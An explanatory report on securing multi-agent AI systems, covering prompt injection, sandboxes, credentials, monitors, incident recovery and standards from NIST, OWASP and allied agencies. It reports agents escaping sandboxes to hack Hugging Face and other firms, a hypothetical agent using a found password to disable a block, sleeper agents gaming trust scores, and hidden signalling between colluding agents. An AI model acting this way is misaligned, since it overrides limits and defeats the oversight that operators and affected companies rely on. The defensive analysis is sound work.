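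The verifier in these tests was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an attacker could write text designed to fool it. SAFEFLOW also lets agents earn more trust through good conduct, using a score based on the beta distribution and a suggested threshold of 0.98. If every operation counts equally, a sleeper agent could easily pass that threshold with 49 clean operations, since 50/51 is just over 0.98.

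*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that lets an action proceed until just before its effect becomes irreversible, so monitoring doesn't have to interrupt every step. The mailer's message could wait in an outbox while the monitor checks it and the coder continues working on the price table. The monitor sees what crosses the agent's boundary, such as messages to other parties, but not the agent's temporary files. It can hold back an effect only if the agent has no channel that bypasses the monitor.

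### Confining the agent

A sandbox can close off those other ways out. Errico and colleagues recommend running MCP servers in containers, isolated environments that share a computer's operating system. This is especially important for local servers, because a malicious one could otherwise read any file the user can.

A network allowlist limits which addresses the program may contact. If the coder can reach only the company's file store and a library of software packages, it can't upload the customer list to a free conversion service or avoid the rule about attachments by opening its own connection. But if the allowlist includes a public website for sharing code, the coder could publish the customer list there, so the company also has to control what the coder sends to permitted addresses.

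Errico and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data if someone plants an instruction in content it reads. The company could split these abilities within its team, so that the coder reads private files, the researcher reads untrusted pages and the mailer sends messages. This protects the data only if the messages between the agents don't recombine the abilities. The company could, for example, let the researcher pass on only supplier names and prices, in fixed fields with no room for conditions or requests.

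If the company rents its machines, it can use hardware attestation to check what is running on them. A protected part of the processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a built-in key. The company releases the mailer's password only if the fingerprint matches an approved version, which makes it harder for the provider to substitute another program. But the fingerprint, like the mailer's certificate, stays the same when the mailer follows a planted instruction.

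The sandbox itself can also fail. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, agents had the legitimate goal of solving a cybersecurity benchmark. According to AGNTCY, they exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. Looking for anything that would help them finish the task, they then moved across other infrastructure and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. AGNTCY presents this as a route the agents discovered themselves, so blocking outside attackers or filtering for planted instructions would not have stopped them.

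AGNTCY blames the practice of giving authority to an agent instead of tying that authority to a task. This probably explains only part of the failure, since a program can escape through a software flaw without a token. Narrow credentials could have limited what the agents reached afterwards. A separate firewall outside the sandbox might also have kept them off the internet, provided it didn't share the flaw.

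### Recovering after the agent is gone

Removing a compromised agent does not undo what it has already done. Suppose the coder read the planted instruction on Monday, then created two helper agents, gave each a token and scheduled a nightly script. When the company shuts the coder down on Tuesday evening, after the mail has gone out, the helpers, their tokens and the script remain.

| What remains | What recovery requires |
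|---|---|
| The planted note and six notes based on it | Delete or correct all seven, then redo the work that relied on them |
| The coder's credentials | Cancel its access tokens and any refresh tokens, which can obtain new ones |
| Two helper agents | Stop them, cancel their tokens and trace what they wrote or created |
| The nightly script | Remove it and undo any changes it has made |
| The customer list at the outside address | Warn the customers, since the company can't recall the data |

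The company should first block changes to the memory, then stop the agents and cancel their credentials, and only then repair the memory. If it cleans the memory while an agent is still running, the agent can write the planted instruction back a minute later.

Cancelling a token may not take effect immediately, because many servers check only the token's signature and expiry time. If the company cancels a one-hour token after five minutes, such a server will accept it for another 55 minutes. With a five-minute lifetime, the longest delay is five minutes, but agents have to renew their tokens more often. Servers can instead check each token with the issuer at every use, which makes each request slower and stops all work if the issuer goes offline. AGNTCY applies its policy on each call, so a change can take effect on the next call.

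Revocation is harder when the helpers belong to other companies. A2A has no standard way to withdraw authority from every agent in a chain. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a way to spread revocations between agents and organisations, but it is still a draft. Yang and colleagues consider revocation an open problem once credentials or the data derived from them have spread.

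The company could repair the memory by restoring Sunday's backup, but if the agents have written 500 entries since then and only seven are affected, it would also lose 493 good ones. A record of how entries depend on one another would let it remove just the seven.

SAFEFLOW keeps such a record by logging the source, destination and status of each action and tracking which steps rely on others. When a step fails, the system can roll back or replan the later steps that depend on it. Li and colleagues tested coordination in 25 multi-agent scenarios where agents competed for shared resources, so the results don't show how well the system would recover from a takeover.

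It is also hard to tell whether one piece of text depends on another. If the coder read the planted note and repeated its idea in different words, a search for the original sentence would miss the copy. The company could instead treat everything the coder wrote after reading the note as suspect. That might be 200 entries when only six used the note, so someone would have to review them all or discard them all, including the 194 that didn't use it.

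### What the controls cost

If a person must approve every file the team sends, and the team sends 300 files a day, approvals at 20 seconds each take 100 minutes a day. After hundreds of harmless requests, that person may stop reading them carefully. A rule that covers only the customer folder might require three approvals a day, which leaves time to check each address, but it would miss sensitive files saved elsewhere.

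Strict rules also remove some of the flexibility that makes language-model agents useful. Under Maris, agents can take only predefined actions. If a supplier asks for a document in an unusual format, the team may have to stop until a developer adds a new action.

Central controls give attackers new targets. An attacker who takes over the service that issues identities could create a second mailer with a valid certificate. A monitor that reads every message also gathers the whole team's sensitive data in one place. If the monitor fails, the platform has to stop all work or let agents continue unchecked. Yang and colleagues found little direct research on attacks against shared resources and control systems. Their main example is CORBA, an attack in which blocked agents cause other agents to block.

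A platform can reduce these risks by running several monitors and separating the power to issue identities from the power to change policy. The extra components need maintenance, and agents have to wait if the monitors disagree.

None of these controls prevents harm an agent can do with the authority its job requires. Suppose the booking agent's owner earns a commission from one airline, and the agent always buys that airline's $390 ticket even though a comparable one costs $250. Its identity is genuine, its token covers the purchase, and the payment is below the $400 limit. The company loses $140 per trip, or $14,000 over 100 trips, unless someone compares the tickets with other offers. A $300 limit would reduce the loss to at most $50 per trip, but the agent couldn't book anything on days when the cheapest flight costs more than that.

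## What do standards bodies say can go wrong with AI agents?

Standards bodies and government agencies have begun to publish guidance that applies to AI agents. A company that isn't sure whether its controls are enough can compare them with this guidance, though most companies don't have to follow it.

### Who has to follow the documents

Formal standards go through a long process in which members of a standards body comment and vote on drafts. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, from SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Both cover AI in general, not just agents.

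Companies follow such standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. The company could require the coder's supplier to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Certification would show that the supplier has procedures for managing AI risks, but not that the coder is honest.

US federal agencies must protect their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that NIST maintains. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, including one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The catalogue already includes the principle of least privilege, under which users and programs get only the access their tasks require. An overlay could specify how that principle applies to an agent that takes instructions from another agent.

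AI-Auth, the proposal to give agents SPIFFE identities, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, nobody has to follow it, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.

Voluntary guidance from a government agency is finished advice, but organisations don't have to follow it. Industry lists have even less official standing. The best known for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the non-profit security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. Such a list can still matter if buyers and auditors use it as a checklist.

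### What NIST wanted to know

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on securing AI agents. The centre asked which threats are specific to agents, how developers can prevent and measure them, and how companies can limit and monitor agents after deployment. Its examples of threats included planted instructions, deliberately corrupted models, and uncompromised models that still endanger security, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal.

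In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026), NIST plans to draft voluntary guidelines that industry could build on when writing standards, help remove obstacles to open protocols, and study how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. Besides improving security, NIST wants the initiative to cement American dominance in the technology.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the most specific of the early documents, is a concept paper that proposes a project and does not yet give guidance. The project would build example systems from commercial products in NIST's laboratories to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST would then publish a practical guide. The public could comment on the proposal until April 2.

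The project would cover agents that an organisation runs for itself, such as office assistants, security tools and agents that write and deploy software. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, because organisations have less control over them and see less of what they do. The company could therefore use the guide for its own mailer, but not for an unknown agent from a public registry. The standards under consideration included MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, but not A2A.

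Many of the paper's questions have no easy answer, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. If an employee asks why last month's deliveries were late, the agent might need the order system, the warehouse records or the staff's email. An agent with access to all three could read a great deal of unrelated private correspondence, but one with no access would have to stop and ask at every step.

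Data can also become sensitive only when an agent combines it. Suppose an employee may see the staff directory and each department's total payroll, but no individual salaries. One department's annual total was $300,000 in May and $355,000 in June, and the directory shows that one person joined and nobody left. If no one else's pay changed, an agent that reads both sources can work out for the employee that the newcomer earns $55,000.

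Booth and colleagues also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval so that the person can't later deny giving it, and how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intentions. Such a log would preserve whatever reasons the coder wrote down, but it wouldn't show whether they were the real ones.

The paper includes questions about how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage when prevention fails.

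### Old mistakes with passwords and permissions

In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August 27, 2026), which drew on the public comments, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are repeating mistakes that security staff have fought for decades, because the insecure way to get an agent working is often the fastest.

One such mistake is giving an agent a person's password. If the coding agent logs in as Maria and deletes a folder, the log records Maria as the one who deleted it. She can't prove that she didn't, and anyone who did delete a folder could blame an agent. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log would then show that the coding agent acted on Maria's behalf.

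This is harder to arrange for consumers. An online shop doesn't control its customers' agents, and if a customer gives an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Work on issuing separate credentials to such agents is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

Another mistake is to give agents long-lived keys. Anyone who has such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents make this problem worse because they carry keys across many tools and networks and read files and logs themselves.

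Agents can also do more with excess permissions than people usually do. An employee with access to a thousand files may open ten in a week, while an agent can go through all of them in minutes. The agent may also try several ways to reach its goal, including tools that nobody expected it to use. Fisher and Galluzzo say an agent could delete entire datasets or codebases. They add that tight permissions may not be enough, because an agent can look for a software flaw or a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

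These problems occur together when someone runs an agent on a laptop under their own account. The agent can do whatever that person can do, and the organisation has no central record that the agent exists. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep running agents this way because it is convenient, so they recommend confining the agents in a sandbox or similar protective software.

Many companies rely on human approval to catch whatever the other controls miss, but an agent that asks too often, even one that isn't malicious, can lead people to approve requests by reflex. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this danger to an attack in which an intruder with a stolen password sends its owner repeated login prompts until the owner taps "approve". MCP lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. Its rules warn developers not to use this for sensitive information, because an agent that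 obtained a password this way could impersonate the user.

Some AI companies are trying out "flight plans", in which a person approves all the planned actions together in advance. If a task takes 40 actions, the person reads one plan instead of 40 requests. But a plan can cover only what someone foresaw. In the example where the coder used a free conversion service, the employee might have approved a sensible plan before anyone knew that the coder couldn't produce the file format. The platform would have to stop the coder when it left the plan, and a person would still have to decide.

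Several of the technical remedies come from the IETF. They include ways to request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category, and to tie a token to its holder's secret key. NIST also points to newer work on narrowing authority along a whole chain of agents. NIST's series continued on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which moves from bad habits to principles for the systems that manage agents' identities.

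### What can go wrong between agents

NIST's identity work mostly concerns the link between an agent and the person or system behind it. OWASP's list focuses more on what happens between agents. It starts with agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked, then covers misused tools and abused identities and privileges. Three later entries matter most for multi-agent systems.

The seventh is insecure communication between agents, where agents don't properly check who sent a message, whether someone changed it on the way, or whether it makes sense for the task. An attacker could forge an order from the planner to the mailer, or record a genuine order and send it again a week later. Signatures and expiry times can stop both attacks, but not a harmful order from a compromised planner.

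The eighth entry, cascading failures, covers faults that grow as they spread from agent to agent. The first fault can be an attack or an ordinary mistake. Suppose the researcher misreads a price of $19.00 as $1.90. The coder ranks that supplier first, the planner orders 5,000 units, and a stock agent cancels the standing order with the old supplier. The bill is $85,500 higher than the team expected, and the old supplier may already have sold its stock to someone else. Every agent after the researcher correctly processed the number it received. A check between agents could have stopped the error, for example by holding any price below half of last month's until a person confirms it.

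The tenth entry is rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose or authorised scope and act harmfully or deceptively. OWASP focuses on the agent's behaviour, whatever caused it. In the customer list leak, the coder could fit this entry whether it was malicious, compromised or using the conversion service on its own initiative. The entry is useful to someone who has to stop the coder at once, but less useful to someone who has to repair the system, because the three cases need different repairs.

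OWASP drew on the judgment of security practitioners to compile its list, so an entry indicates that they take a danger seriously but not how often it occurs.

NIST and OWASP share most of their concerns, including agents hijacked by outsiders, agents with too much access, and people who approve an agent's requests without scrutiny. NIST puts more weight on accountability, because access control depends on knowing who did what. Both also recognise that an agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker, but this risk received much more official attention after the summer of 2026.

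### Agents that nobody told to misbehave

According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that summer that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites. In one case, the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used the skill that their test was meant to measure but went far beyond their instructions. In another, Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Many of the companies' researchers said the total could be in the hundreds or even thousands. That is a guess, but its size suggests how poor the monitoring was.

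On October 16, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the official response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies add that these may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Johnson describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing these test environments.

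The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Johnson describes as the term the government now prefers. An "SI agent" here is a system with at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools. This includes the company's coder, not only a future machine that outperforms people at everything.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight, but they can be implicit. Uploading customer data to a free conversion service can therefore count as a control incident even if the company has no written rule against it.

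"Uninstructed" rules out direction by an adversary as well as by the operator, so the agencies don't treat actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. Applied to Tuesday's mail, the definition separates explanations that look identical in the logs:

| Why the customer list left the company | Who instructed the action? | Control incident? |
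|---|---|---|
| The coder's script picked the wrong file | Nobody | Probably, since the definition doesn't require intent |
| The supplier built the coder to steal customer lists | The supplier | No |
| The coder followed an instruction from a web page | The author of the page | No |
| The coder used an outside conversion service on its own initiative | Nobody | Yes, if the action was significant |

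The two incidents caused by an adversary fall under NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers any event that unlawfully endangers information or a computer system. NIST, NSA and CISA say that a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a system or information as its target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. A control incident can also happen without a cyberattack, and the agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

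The definition is clear but harder to apply during an incident. To classify Tuesday's mail, the company has to rule out an adversary, which means searching everything the coder read. If the coder read 300 notes and web pages that week, overlooking one sentence could lead the company to put the event in the wrong category. The company therefore has to contain the agent before it knows which kind of incident this is.

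Some events also have two causes. Suppose an instruction planted in a web page tells the coder to email the customer list, and the platform blocks the email. The coder then finds an administrator's password in an old log and uses it to turn off the block. The planted instruction didn't include anything about the password, so it isn't clear whether turning off the block counts as a result of the injection or as an uninstructed action.

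The agencies have described the term inconsistently. In a press release four days after the guidance, NSA (2026) referred to significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This wording would include the web-page case that the guidance excludes, because the user doesn't intend the effects of a prompt injection. It also seems to require a real-world effect, whereas under the guidance an incident need not affect any outside party. Two companies using different versions would report different numbers of incidents.

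The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. For example, if a firewall blocks the coder's upload to the conversion service, no data leaves the company, but the company learns that the coder will attempt such uploads.

### Preparing for an agent that looks for gaps

The ten practices follow the course of an incident, from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Preparation begins with familiar controls: agents should have only the access their tasks require, and they should reach the network through a monitored gateway, preferably one that permits only listed addresses.

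These controls rest on a less familiar assumption, which is that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect this. For example, if an agent looking for a way around an obstacle reads a password in an old log, the company has in effect given the agent that password, even though leaving it there may seem a minor lapse when only honest employees can read the log.

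Organisations should also give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions. The company could tell the coder not to send customer files to any outside service, and to stop and ask if it lacks a tool. Such instructions take little effort to write and might have prevented the upload to the conversion service. They would not stop a malicious coder, whose supplier built it to ignore them.

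For systems with several agents, the agencies recommend limiting communication to intended channels, so that agents can't coordinate without authorisation. In the company's team, the mailer would take orders only from the planner, and the researcher couldn't leave messages for the coder in file names or calendar entries. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the platform starts each task on a fresh machine and wipes it afterwards, an agent can't leave notes there for later agents. The shared memory is an exception, because the team needs notes from one day to do the next day's work.

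Organisations should look for other ways an agent could persist after its task ends. The agencies are particularly concerned about an agent that copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or runs a model where nobody monitors it. For example, an agent with a key to an outside model could have that model plan its next steps. The company's logs would show the agent's requests to that model, but perhaps not the reasoning behind them.

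The agencies also recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined situations, and building systems that respond automatically. The company might block the coder's network access after a request to an unlisted address, and respond to any use of a credential that the platform didn't issue by ending the task and cancelling the credential. Automatic rules act quickly, which matters if an agent can do damage within seconds, but a badly chosen rule can stop legitimate work just as quickly.

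Before relying on such controls, an organisation should have both people and AI systems try to break them. The agencies want AI systems to take part only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. Without that limit, an AI tester that exceeded its instructions could cause the kind of incident the test was meant to prevent.

Organisations should also prepare by running drills, setting criteria for rating an incident's severity, and opening a channel through which outsiders can report one. Outside reports matter because the victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may notice it before the company that runs the agent does. The agencies still list a shared system of severity scores as future work, so for now two laboratories may rate the same incident differently.

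The guidance also recommends independent auditors. Johnson reports a dispute over who should fill that role. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Security firms and research organisations have different strengths, since a firm that knows how to investigate a break-in may know little about why a model attempted it.

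### Watching, stopping and restarting

The practices on detection call for monitoring unexpected activity and for validating and securing the monitors. If a monitor loses its connection to half of the agents, it raises fewer alarms, which can look like a drop in unexpected activity. Staff can check for this failure by staging harmless violations, like the planted test instructions described earlier. They also have to keep the monitor's settings and logs out of the agents' reach, because an agent that looks for ways around obstacles may try to get around the monitor too.

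METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments. He blamed the amount of data. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 tests a day with 400 actions each, or two million actions in total. At ten seconds per action, reviewing them would take people about 5,600 hours, a full day's work for roughly 700 reviewers. AI monitors can review every action, but a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same things they do.

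Johnson presents the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. The passage he quotes supports a narrower reading, because it concerns who should test the controls before an organisation deploys them. Security experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. For the laboratory in the example, that could mean having an AI monitor read all two million actions and people review a few hundred, some flagged by the monitor and some chosen at random to show what it misses.

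When something goes wrong, the agencies want organisations both to preserve evidence and to shut down the unwanted activity. These aims can conflict because evidence may exist only in the memory of a running machine. Switching the machine off destroys that evidence, while leaving it on gives the agent more time to act. The conflict is worse with single-use machines, which the platform wipes by design. The company can reduce it by copying logs to separate storage as the agent works, and by disconnecting the machine from the network before switching it off.

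Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for shutdown policies, which govern when to take a model or a test offline. Such a policy is easiest to write before an incident, because a team that has already spent weeks and a large budget on a test will tend to find reasons to continue it, especially if the agent's odd behaviour might be harmless.

Before agents resume work, an organisation should verify and strengthen its containment. This matters especially after an agent does something it wasn't instructed to do, because a clean copy of the coder may make the same choice again unless the task, the permissions or the model changes. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks.

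The last three practices concern reporting to affected parties, to the government and to the public. After the upload to the conversion service, customers would want to know which of their details had left the company. The government could compare the case with others and notice that several companies' agents had failed in the same way. Other developers would want enough technical detail to look for the same weakness, but publishing that detail too early could help attackers.

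Reporting under the guidance is voluntary, so the numbers are hard to interpret. A company that looks carefully for incidents and reports 20 appears less safe than one that looks carelessly and reports two. Near-misses are even easier to leave unreported, because they harm no one outside the company and outsiders may never ask about them.

### Who has to act after an incident

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contributed to the same agent. Suppose the coder that used the conversion service ran on one company's model, with tools and instructions added by a supplier. The business using the coder gave it access to the customer folder, and an employee made a vague request. The model's developer may know whether other agents have done the same thing, but only the supplier can read the coder's full instructions, and only the business knows whose data left the folder.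 If each waits for another to report the incident, it may go unreported.

NIST discussed such problems with more than 400 people from government, industry and universities at a workshop in May 2026. Its notice of the findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2, 2026), lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the tasks that remain. Besides control incidents, participants considered attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse and malfunction, so the company could ask about all four explanations of Tuesday's mail under one heading.

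NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources for model developers. The update could help organisations decide what to do in the first hours after a leak, such as that of a customer list, when nobody yet knows whether an adversary asked for the data. The October definition leaves that decision to each organisation.

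## Where do multi-agent security research and standards work agree and differ?

Researchers worry about many of the same dangers as standards bodies and government agencies, but often recommend different remedies. Researchers offer detectors, filters and protocols, while standards bodies and agencies offer guidance on how to run agents and respond when they go wrong.

Most of this comparison involves *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026. The six agencies cover both attacks on agents and harm that agents cause unprompted, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

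| Concern | Research technique | Provision in standards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Signed messages; one identity per owner | A separate key for each agent; a registry of approved agents |
| False reports | Voting, filtering, reputation scores | Warnings that errors cascade when agents trust each other |
| Spread of planted instructions | Graph detectors, tracing, information-flow labels | Records of where prompts and data came from |
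| Collusion | Network conditions for identifying colluders | Communication only over intended channels |
| Misuse of delegated authority | Narrowing tokens, reference monitors | Least privilege; a link from each agent to a person |
| A hostile host | Execution traces, encrypted functions, trusted hardware | NIST's 1999 guide, withdrawn in 2018; supply-chain checks |
| Uninstructed action | A few studies of teams without attackers | Ten practices for control incidents |
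| Recovery | Tracing and repairing memory; rollback | Containment checks before a restart; a preference for reversible actions |

Research and standards work come closest on impersonation and delegated authority, because both draw on the same identity technology. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise developers to give every agent its own cryptographic keys and to connect agents through mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are. The agencies also advise operators to refuse any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. On a FIPA platform, the planner couldn't tell a stranger's mailer from the real one by looking at the directory. With these controls, the stranger's mailer couldn't connect unless someone had approved it.

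Both groups also know what such checks miss. In one scenario from the six agencies, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. This is another confused deputy attack, which stronger keys wouldn't prevent.

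On collusion, researchers study what the honest agents can still find out, while NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to close the channels that colluders would use. Closing channels is a sensible start, but two agents can still hide signals in ordinary messages on an approved channel. Guidance could borrow more from the research by turning its theoretical limits into rules that an auditor can check, such as requiring three independently run agents to confirm every large supplier quote.

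The discussion rarely covers hostile hosts any more, even though many companies now run their agents on rented machines. Researchers and standards bodies agree that recovery is important, but researchers have tested it less than prevention. TechInformed emphasises the agencies' identity controls, while TinyFish emphasises their advice to favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. TinyFish takes this to mean that companies should design for recovery instead of correctness. That goes a little far, because some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a stranger then reads.

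### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

In a comparison published in March 2026, researchers tried to measure the gaps across a wider set of documents. They listed 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories and scored 16 security frameworks on each threat. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for direct and specific measures. Its coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2.

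OWASP's agentic security work covered the most threats, 126 (65.3%), but it scored 3 on only 28 of them (14.5% of the total). Two frameworks tied for second at 62.2%: a generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department and ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework covered 48.7%. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covered 52.8% but had specific measures for 9.8% of the threats, more than the Defense Department's toolkit (4.7%) or ATFAA-SHIELD (3.1%). A company that wants countermeasures it can apply directly might therefore prefer ATLAS to either second-placed framework.

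Non-determinism was the least covered category, with an average score of 1.231, so at most 23% of its scores were 2 or higher. An agent may act differently when it meets the same situation twice, so passing a security test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. Data leakage averaged 1.340 and the exploitation of trust between agents averaged 1.369. Even memory poisoning, the best-covered category, averaged 1.578, well short of 2, which the researchers had set as the minimum to expect.

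These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers divided up the threats. Data leakage has 34 items and injection has seven, so leakage counts almost five times as much towards the total. Splitting each injection item into five would change the frameworks' measured coverage, even if the frameworks stayed the same.

Generative AI also helped draw up the list. Experts then validated it, but the researchers describe the items as plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. All 16 frameworks scored 1 on five items, which the researchers present as the frontier for future work. Three of the five concern specialised planning algorithms, and another is a catch-all for "other" risks of trust between agents, which is too vague for any framework to give specific guidance on.

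The paper's summary states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but its results contradict this. OWASP's work covers 65.3% of all the threats, so it must cover at least that share of the threats in at least one category.

Some of the low scores reflect a document's age or purpose. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published its framework in June 2023, before teams of language-model agents were common. The lowest score, 6.2%, went to guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit that deal mainly with ethics and oversight. OWASP, by contrast, wrote its list for agents. The researchers also drew on existing threat catalogues, including OWASP's, to describe the dangers, which may have raised OWASP's score.

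High coverage is also weak evidence of protection, because the researchers scored documents, not running systems. A framework could list a specific measure for every threat, and those measures could still fail. The comparison predates the six agencies' guidance of May and the practices of October. Both cover agents that behave unexpectedly, so including them would probably have raised the scores for non-determinism.

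### Attackers, accidents and what each side measures

Most of the research starts with an attacker, while the October practices concern agents that misbehave without being told to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case that fits neither approach well. A small flaw makes a team of agents replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. With the system in this state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which plants instructions that spread to other agents. Simulating only the malicious tool would miss the flaw that led to its selection. Under the October definition, an investigator would have to decide how much of the damage an adversary had instructed.

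The two groups also judge success differently. Researchers report what share of compromised agents a detector catches, while official guidance describes what an organisation should do. A company could follow the advice to monitor for unexpected activity with a detector that catches only one attack in twenty. Even a detector that catches 95% of attacks would not help if nobody read its alerts in time. The October practices partly connect the two approaches by asking organisations to validate their monitors. Published detection rates, reported with the number of false alarms, would give organisations a benchmark for doing so.

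Some researchers have tried to connect their work with standards. The 2025 survey *Agentic AI Security* presents standards as organisational safeguards that complement technical defences. One of its examples is MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance method for analysing threats layer by layer, from the underlying model up to a whole ecosystem of agents.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) matches a specific design to the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage). A coordinator agent defines the system's security posture and context, which covers governing and mapping. Sentinel agents watch for attacks, which counts as measuring, and responses by either kind of agent count as managing. This helps a company see where sentinels would fit into its existing procedures. But the match is no evidence that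 the design works, because a sentinel that missed every attack would still count as measuring.

Neither security research nor standards work has dealt much with unknown agents. The NIST identity project that Booth and colleagues proposed leaves agents from untrusted sources for later. Research on false reports and collusion assumes that some members are hostile, but almost all the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited used fixed teams. As a result, there is little tested guidance from either side for a planner that adds an unknown agent in the middle of a task.

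Outsiders can also be the victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the practices mainly address the organisations that run the agents, and a company whose server an agent has entered needs protection before anyone contacts it. Research on attackers applies fully to that company, because it has to keep the agent out whether or not someone told the agent to break in.

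### Do methods built for attackers work on uninstructed actions?

For the organisation that runs the agent, the motive matters more, and some defenses carry over better than others.

Limits on permissions work the same way whatever the motive behind a harmful action. The six agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Although nobody attacked this agent, removing its permission to change the update settings would prevent this, just as it would if an intruder had taken over the agent and tried to disable the updates.

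However, an agent that is trying to finish its task may test the limits harder than a planted instruction does. Suppose a platform offers 50 routes by which a file could leave, and each has a 1% chance of standing open by mistake. A planted instruction that names one route succeeds 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, an agent that tries every route finds an open one with probability

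1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A company that has tested its controls only against fixed attacks should also test them against an agent that is free to look for other ways around them.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer's escapes, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Her claim that nobody can contain what they can't see is right about routes that nobody thought to close, because a laboratory will learn of those only if a monitor records an agent using one. The claim is too strong for firewalls, which block an upload whether or not anyone notices the attempt.

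Detectors carry over less well to uninstructed actions. G-Safeguard already struggled with a kind of attack it hadn't seen in training, and when the coder sends a file to a free conversion service, there is no attacker's text to recognise. BlindGuard and AcMAS seem more promising because they learn what normal work looks like from runs without attacks. But those runs can still contain uninstructed actions. If the coder used the conversion service in several of the 50 or so runs behind AcMAS's profile of normal reasoning, the profile would include that habit. All three systems were tested on attacks, so their value against uninstructed actions is mostly inferred.

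Tracing is useful for a different purpose, which is to give the company evidence it needs to classify the incident. PropGuard might follow the upload back to the coder and find nothing harmful before it, which would be evidence that no outsider had asked for the upload. The repair is less useful, because cleaning the coder's memory doesn't remove the cause.

A record of past conduct can reveal habits of this kind if they occur often enough. If the coder uses an outside service in one task out of 200, it has about a 61% chance of completing 100 tasks without doing so. The company would then see a perfect record and might give the coder more permissions.

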